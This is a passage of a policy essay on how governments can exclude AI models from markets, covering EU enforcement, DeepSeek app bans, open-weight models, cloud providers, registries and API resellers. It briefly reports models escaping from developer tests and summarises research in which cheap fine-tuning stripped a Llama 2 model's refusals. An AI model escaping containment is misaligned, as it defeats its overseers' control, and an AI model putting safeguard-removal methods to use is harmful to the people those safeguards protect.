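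Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of early December, the Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These incidents are an awkward first case for this power because they happened while the companies were testing their models. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be a poor remedy because it stops customers from using a model, but the developer could keep running it in its own laboratory, where the accidents occurred.

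### Market size and the Brussels effect

The best reason to take the EU's threat seriously is that few developers can do without its market. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies often apply EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires them to. Bradford gives five conditions for it: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that would be costly to make in separate versions.

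Apple's phones illustrate the last condition. The EU required a common charging port, and in 2023 Apple switched to it worldwide, since making a different iPhone for Europe would have been wasteful. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, the company did so only in Europe. It could use software to limit that change by country.

Some AI safety duties resemble the charging port. A developer trains one model for customers everywhere, and a test of whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack gives the same result in Paris and Chicago, so once the company has paid for the test, limiting it to Europe saves nothing. Other duties are easier to confine to Europe, because a developer can add a filter only for European users or launch a model there three months late. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in their 2022 study *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise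 expected the effect to be strong for some of the EU's AI rules and weak for others.

Technical standards can extend the EU's influence further. The AI Act presumes that companies following recognized standards comply with the law, so whoever writes the standards helps set the conditions for entering the European market. Hacker and colleagues argue that this gives the EU considerable leverage over American and Chinese firms, particularly while the United States has no equivalent law.

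The Commission can also exclude one model without cutting Europeans off from AI. If it withdrew a developer's newest model, most customers could return to the previous version or try a rival. Users would therefore lose little, which makes the threat more believable. The company would face less pressure if its customers stayed with its older models. But developers compete largely on who has the best model, and a company could lose many business clients if it couldn't offer its latest one for a year.

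### Reasons for doubt

The Commission has never forced a general-purpose AI model off the market, so a company has no past case from which to estimate p, the chance that it would. The closest precedent for acting quickly is from March 2022, when the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A court upheld the ban on RT's French branch that July. But the EU imposed that ban under sanctions law, during a war, on outlets controlled by a hostile government, and an American chatbot with 159 million European users would have many more defenders.

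EU enforcement against American technology companies has been slow. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. AI developers now release several generations of models in that time, so the AI Office could finish a case about a model after its developer has retired it.

A staff shortage may slow it further. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has some outside help, though. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according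 to Cornelißen.

The European Commission has also told companies that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when these are not enough. This is sensible with cooperative developers, but a less cooperative one can expect plenty of warning before a withdrawal, and can wait to see how serious the Commission is before making a costly concession.

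Europe's reliance on American AI makes a broad exclusion hard to sustain. After the US order against Anthropic in June, the Commission could only insist that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). European businesses would also lobby against losing their suppliers. In July 2025, nearly 50 large companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules, according to Dawn. The EU did not delay its powers over general-purpose models, but it postponed the rules on high-risk uses, so companies have seen that lobbying can move a deadline.

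In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all the Act's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to check developers' claims itself because, according to Uuk, the strictest duties now rest largely on what companies report about their own models.

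### American retaliation

President Donald Trump has treated European digital rules as a trade issue. In February 2025 he ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. That August he threatened countries that kept such rules with new tariffs and limits on chip exports. The tariffs could cost European carmakers or farmers far more than a dispute over an AI model would cost its developer.

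The conflict worsened after the fine against X in December 2025. The US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral among others. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and four people who worked for groups that campaign against hate speech or disinformation. Officials who enforce AI rules now have to consider consequences for themselves as well as economic ones.

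The Commission designated ChatGPT in late August 2026 even though, according to BSS, American threats were still a concern. These threats have not stopped EU enforcement, but the measures so far have been mild. A €120 million fine and new duties would hurt an American company much less than losing the European market. The reaction to the fine suggests that a withdrawal order could provoke a much harsher one.

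Two events in 2026 weakened Trump's position but did not remove the threat. In February the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, which left him to rely on other trade laws. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. The EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. But the president still controls visas and has considerable power over tariffs, and his term runs until January 2029.

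### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have often delayed products in Europe or withheld them there. The best-known cases mostly concerned privacy and competition law, so they are weak evidence that strict AI rules drive companies away.

| Product | Legal concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Privacy | Launched in the EU in July 2023, two months after a launch in 180 other countries and territories |
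| Apple Intelligence | Competition | Reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after American ones |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Mainly privacy | License terms excluded EU developers from 2024 |

When Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, the reason it gave was the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with theirs, and Apple argued that this could endanger users' privacy and security.

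Meta's case is less clear-cut. In July 2024 the company said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which can interpret images as well as text, because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That could refer to almost any rule, but the immediate dispute was about training AI on Europeans' posts, which Meta had paused the month before at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, which suggests it objected more to how EU regulators applied the law than to the law's wording. It kept offering its text-only models in the EU. The excluded Llama models were open-weight, so Meta had to rely on a license condition to keep Europeans from using them.

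The code of practice is better evidence of how developers respond to the AI Act itself. The code sets out detailed ways to meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, especially on copyright.

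Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This was a genuine objection to AI rules, but Meta stayed in the European market. It is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

Most leading developers therefore promised to follow the EU's safety rules a year before the Commission could punish violations. The prospect of fines or exclusion probably contributed, but signing also required little change, since several of these companies already published safety policies with much of the same content. Keeping the promise will be harder when the Commission asks one of them to hold back a profitable model.

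### Pooling markets

A group of countries could make exclusion more costly by acting together. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their plan works through governments instead of judging each company directly:

1. Countries agree on minimum safety standards and create an international organization to monitor them.
2. The organization checks whether each country has adequate AI rules and enforces them. If so, it certifies that country.
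3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them specialized inputs such as advanced chips.
4. A country that improves its rules can gain certification and regain access.

This gives developers a reason to lobby their own government for stricter regulation, because even a careful company loses its export markets if its country fails the inspection. It also means small countries don't have to confront a large developer alone.

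The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. From 1990 its members banned imports of these chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they banned exports to those countries. They also restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider that met the same limits could qualify for an exemption, so the restrictions depended more on a country's conduct than on its membership. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

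The economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade restrictions were central to the protocol's success. Without them, factories could have moved to countries that had not joined and kept exporting. Each new member also made staying outside more expensive, because outsiders lost another trading partner. Members rarely had to carry out their threat to restrict trade.

But the protocol had other advantages. Chemical companies were developing substitutes and could profit from the change. Poorer countries received money and extra time to comply. The United States, the largest producer, supported the agreement from the start, whereas an AI coalition might have to act against American companies over their government's objections.

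Enforcement would also be harder for AI. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but they cannot easily tell whether an uncertified model was used to design it. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem with goods made using the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics. They considered restricting these goods but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Most products made with AI would pose the same problem. A coalition would have a better chance of barring direct access to uncertified hosted models, because it could act against the companies that sell them.

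The protocol also spared any country from having to go first, because it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. An AI agreement could also wait until its members formed a large enough market. If the threshold were based on the computing power used to develop AI, the United States could probably block the agreement by staying out. If it were based on the number of customers, the agreement could start without the United States, but its members would have to give up many of the best models until the United States joined.

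## Open-weight models: DeepSeek and the limits of a ban

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and let anyone download its parameters. DeepSeek's free chatbot app topped Apple's download charts within days. By the end of June, authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany had acted against the app because of how DeepSeek handled users' data. None restricted the parameters, so people and companies there could still run the model on their own computers or through another provider.

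### Three countries and one app

Garante Privacy, the Italian authority that had suspended ChatGPT two years earlier, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The two companies behind the service replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that EU privacy law did not apply to them. They also said they had removed the app from Italian app stores. The authority rejected the legal argument and ordered them on 30 January to stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). Its staff had checked the service that day and found that the app was gone, but the website was still up and existing users could log in.

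The order did not change that. OpenAI had responded to the same kind of order by blocking access from Italy, but DeepSeek left its website open. The authority then wrote to an association of internet providers, pointing out the violation. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the authority could not demand a network block because Italian law allows one for illegal gambling and pirated football but not for breaches of privacy. The providers said they were open to dialogue but blocked nothing.

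DeepSeek eventually made a concession to a different Italian authority. In January 2026 the competition regulator closed a consumer protection case after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false, Reuters reported.

About 1.2 million people in South Korea were using DeepSeek's smartphone app in late January 2025, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from the country's app stores on the recommendation of the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). Existing users could keep the app, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025), and the website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

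The company made several changes while downloads were suspended, most of which Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) dates:

- 17 March: DeepSeek let users refuse the use of what they typed for training.
- 28 March: It submitted a new privacy policy.
- 10 April: It stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance.
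- 28 April: It put the app back in the stores with a Korean-language policy and an option to refuse transfers of data abroad.

DeepSeek also added age checks and fixed some security flaws. It said it had never recorded how users typed, and it deleted a clause stating that it did.

The app returned before the PIPC had verified whether the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted, according to an official cited in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulator said DeepSeek was free to return after at least partly following its recommendations, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

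Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek) reports that Kamp did not fine the company because she could not have enforced a fine in China. Instead, on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The two companies had to review the report promptly but could decide for themselves whether to act on it.

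By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. American app stores had dropped TikTok under a law that threatened them with enormous fines, but Kamp's notice did not oblige Apple or Google to remove anything. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* also reasonably objects that Kamp's method could make the two companies judges of complicated privacy disputes and leave an app illegal in one EU country but legal in another.

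The regulators' demands probably explain the difference in results better than the size of their markets does. South Korea accepted transfers of data to China as long as users knew about them and could refuse, which DeepSeek could arrange with a new policy and a few settings. Kamp wanted proof that data in China had protection equivalent to the EU's. Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data that companies hold, so DeepSeek would probably have had to store German users' data somewhere else. Italy gave DeepSeek no list of conditions, although it had given OpenAI nine.

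DeepSeek also told the Korean regulator that it considered the market important, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply* (2025). At the same briefing, held during the suspension, the regulator's chair called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", though he wanted agencies to watch for security problems. That is consistent with a suspension on privacy grounds, because a Korean company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers sends no data to China.

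Microsoft also treated the app and the model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, while the company was selling access to R1 through its own cloud. Banning the app is a sensible response to concerns about where the data goes, but it does very little to address concerns about what the model can do, because the same model is available elsewhere.

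### Where an order can reach a model

A downloadable model passes through several parties between its developer and its end user. A government can give orders at each step, but each step involves different people and leaves different gaps in enforcement.

| Step | What an order can stop | Who has to obey | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The release of a model, and later versions | A developer with staff, sales or assets within reach | Every copy already released |
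| Hosting site | Downloads from that site | The site's owner | Copies on foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud company | Ready-made access to the model, and some rented computers | Cloud companies that do business in the country | Foreign clouds, and customers who hide what they run |
| Business that builds on the model | Its use in products and services | Firms with local offices or customers | Modified versions under other names, and quiet internal use |
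| Private user | Very little | Individuals, one at a time | Nearly all private use |

A government would have to watch perhaps a few dozen developers of powerful open-weight models and a handful of large hosting sites. It would also have to watch far more private users, whom it cannot even list.

The developer is the best target if the government can reach it before release. The threat may still be weak, because a download earns the developer nothing directly. The yearly profit from the market, V in the model of the threat, therefore includes only profit from the developer's app, its API and any business contracts. DeepSeek could tell Italy that it had no plans to enter the market and lose little if Italy acted on that statement.

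### Why nobody can recall a download

When Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, the classifier applied to every user. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Downloaded copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer has no record of how people use them. The developer can withdraw the license, which may worry a company with lawyers, but it can't easily enforce the withdrawal against someone whose use it cannot see.

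In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted the model's parameters on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not stop the sharing.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restricting the training of a dangerous model is far easier for a government than containing the model afterward. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy on a one-gigabit connection. Even if everyone deleted their copies, it might be impossible to prove this to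 another country.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more powerful AI. Most safety rules have more modest goals than his. A regulator who wants to protect children from explicit answers, for example, doesn't need to find every copy of a model. But the argument about timing applies to ordinary rules too, because the built-in safeguards of an open-weight model are easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one GPU and less than $200 to give Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model a little extra training. Afterward, it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests.

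So a promise of better safeguards, which governments won over Grok, is worth much less from an open-weight developer. Before the release, a government needs to get the developer to agree to test the model and withhold its parameters if it fails. After the release, exclusion can still work against companies that sell the model or build it into their products.

### Hosting sites and Civitai

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites. Hugging Face, the largest, is an American company, so a US court could order it to remove a model. Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, a Chinese company that has much less reason to obey such an order.

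Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generation models, offers a small test of how a hosting site responds to pressure. It blocked visitors from the United Kingdom on 24 July 2025, the day before the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect. The Act required risk assessments and strong age checks, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Civitai said it could not afford to comply.

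Civitai therefore withdrew from Britain instead of making its site safer there. People in Britain could no longer browse the site without a VPN, but the models they had already downloaded kept working, and many were available elsewhere. The block probably gave some protection to children who had never used the site, but it was only a small nuisance to adults who wanted to make fake nude images.

Payment companies had more influence. In May 2025, two months before the British block, Civitai banned models made to depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. The ban applied to users in every country. A site that cannot take card payments may lose most of its income, not just its visitors from one country.

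404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models Civitai banned to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find, since Civitai had displayed them with sample images and Hugging Face did not. But a rule for one hosting site mostly moves the files to another, so a government would have to act against that site as well.

### Cloud companies

Few people own a computer that can run the largest models, so most would have to rent one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies act as enforcers. A cloud company could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model or cut off a customer who breaks the rules. It already knows who pays the bill and how much computing they use.

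A cloud company can easily block a banned model when it offers the model itself. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their catalogs within about ten days of its release, and could remove it as quickly. But a customer can rent a bare machine and copy any model onto it. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but more detailed checks would currently require access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company therefore might not notice that a rented machine was running a banned model, particularly if the customer had renamed the model.

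The proposal also focuses on very large jobs, because these are few and easy to spot. Running an open-weight model for a small group is not a large job. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on other countries joining, since customers could otherwise move to a cloud company abroad. A cloud ban would probably be more effective against a popular service that needs thousands of GPUs than against a small team that needs eight.

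### Registries and the businesses that build on models

A government can also give orders to the businesses that use a model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of the most capable models. Before deploying such a model, its developer would have to report details including its size, the computing power used to train it, its security measures and the results of any safety tests. A developer that did not register would risk a fine set as a percentage of its turnover.

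Other companies would be the main enforcers, because they would have to check that a model was on the register before using it. An unregistered model would therefore lose its business customers, even if its developer ignored the law or had no office in the country. This would exclude the model from the market without a network block.

Registration would not make a model safe, though. McKernon and colleagues leave licensing and mandatory standards out of their proposal to keep the burden on developers low, so a developer could report poor test results and still be on the register. To exclude the model, a government would need a further rule allowing it to refuse or remove an entry. Open-weight models raise another difficulty because anyone can modify them. The proposal would group related models into families, but someone would have to decide when a modified version had become a new model.

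The United States now has a rule of this kind for suppliers to its civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security signed an order against DeepSeek in July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026). Agencies have 60 days to request exceptions, and the order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or classified systems.

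This goes further than anything Italy, South Korea or Germany did, because it applies to the model wherever it runs. The published reasons don't fully support that scope. They mostly concern data stored in China, a risk that largely disappears when an American company runs the model on American servers. The order has one sentence about the models themselves, which is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The evidence it cites is a February 2025 analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app.

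Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told The Register that agencies could carry out the ban on the app and API, but she objected to the rule on other companies' products. "The order doesn't say what 'developed using' means," she said. The phrase might cover a model derived from DeepSeek's, or even a program whose author had once used DeepSeek to write or test some code. Suppliers would have to vouch for their whole supply chain, and nobody could check whether they were right.

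The vagueness may make the order more effective as a threat. A software company that sells to the government has a reason to drop DeepSeek from all its products, because a separate version for federal customers would be expensive and the company still couldn't be sure it complied. The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Technology companies have worried about a broader measure. An industry letter in July 2026 opposed a ban on open models, according to Cornelißen.

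### Large firms usually obey

Supporters of exclusion can reply that it matters little whether hobbyists keep their copies. Banks, hospitals and insurers have compliance departments and obey rules that nobody could enforce against a student with a GPU. They also account for much of the money spent on AI. If they dropped a model, its developer would lose its most valuable customers, even if thousands of people kept using it privately.

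Some evidence suggests that most big companies prefer a model that comes with support from a supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models accounted for 11% of American companies' use of language models, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo has an interest in that result because it is a large investor in Anthropic, which sells hosted models. Companies that do use Chinese models are often easy for a regulator to identify. For example, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

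The reply is strong for rules about consumer protection, privacy or fairness, where most of the possible harm comes from products with many users. It is much weaker for rules about cyberattacks or biological weapons. A criminal group would ignore a ban, needs only one copy of the model, and contributes almost nothing to the developer's revenue. A ban that removes 95% of a model's economic value might therefore leave most of the danger from such attacks in place.

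### Hosted models leak too

Hosted models, like open-weight ones, can be hard to exclude completely. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude is officially available in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve the country, and China requires chatbots for the public to register with its regulator, which neither has done. People there use both services, partly through resellers, even though the companies and the government agree on the exclusion and China runs the world's most elaborate system for blocking websites.

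A reseller opens accounts abroad, often with false details, and runs a relay server that customers in China can reach. The customer pays the reseller in yuan and sends requests to the server, which passes them to OpenAI or Anthropic and returns the answers. The customer therefore needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card, and the provider sees only an account that appears to be outside China. The customer has to trust the reseller, who can read every request and answer and could substitute a cheaper model.

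The trade can be very large. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. It also reported that one reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic was calling for tighter controls on its Chinese rivals when it published these figures, and they include only the accounts it detected.

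In August 2026 China acted against resellers of ChatGPT and Claude access, and some of them closed. Such closures can reduce leakage because a reseller needs working accounts, a server and a way to collect money, and loses its customers if any of these fails. Either government or either company can interrupt the supply at any time, but none of them can cut off an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

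The two kinds of leakage also affect the developer differently. Resold access still earns the developer revenue, but the customers may include rivals who are copying the model, so some of what leaks from a hosted model can end up in an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models as the number of months since the best hosted model reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap at about three months as of 3 December. The leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

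Raschka used general benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of models trained with those tests in mind. The gap is wider in at least one dangerous field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months as of October. Both estimates compare publicly available models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the real frontier than these estimates suggest.

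The use of open-weight models is harder to measure, because nobody can count what runs on private machines. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed about 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

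These shares don't represent the whole market. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models and care about price. Its data exclude everyone who uses the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or a cloud provider, which makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. The data also exclude copies that people run themselves, which has the opposite effect. More than half of the open-weight traffic was role-play, such as interactive stories, so a third of the tokens is probably much less than a third of the economic value. Menlo's 11% is a better guide to business use, despite the firm's interest in the result.

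### What a small gap does to other threats

Good open-weight models also weaken the threat of excluding a hosted one. If a government bans an unsafe chatbot, some of its users will move to a model they can download. The share of the original harm that the ban prevents is roughly

1 − leakage − s × r

where s is the share of use that moves to the open-weight model, and r is how risky that use is compared with the same use of the banned one. Suppose leakage is 20% and half of all use moves to the open-weight model. The rest stops or goes to something harmless.

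| Risk of the open-weight model (r) | Example | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It is too weak for many dangerous tasks | 55% |
| 1 | It is about as capable and as well protected | 30% |
| 2 | It is nearly as capable and users remove its safeguards | −20% |

In the last row, the ban does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the gap in capability matters. While open-weight models are far behind, r is low because they cannot do the most dangerous things. As they catch up, r rises and may pass 1. People with bad intentions are also the most likely to take the trouble to switch, so s may be higher for the use that worries the government.

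When a model is dangerous because of a new ability, a ban mainly delays the danger. By Epoch AI's estimate, excluding the best hosted model for hacking would give defenders about half a year before anyone could download a similar one. That time could be very valuable if they used it to fix software. But keeping the model off the market for three years would add little safety beyond keeping it off for seven months, and the developer could point this out. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it showed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

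A good substitute also makes a ban easier to sustain, as with TikTok in India, so the threat of a ban may become more believable even as the ban itself becomes less useful. A government that cares mainly about its reputation for firmness might impose the ban anyway.

The outcome therefore depends partly on what open-weight developers choose to release. *DeepSeek knüpft Modell-Downloads an Sicherheitsprüfungen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 DeepSeek said it would offer its strongest models for download only after safety checks, under a three-level scheme. If DeepSeek holds back a model that fails, it will keep that model out of circulation, which no government could make it do after release. Other developers would have to do the same, though, because users could turn to any good model released without such checks.
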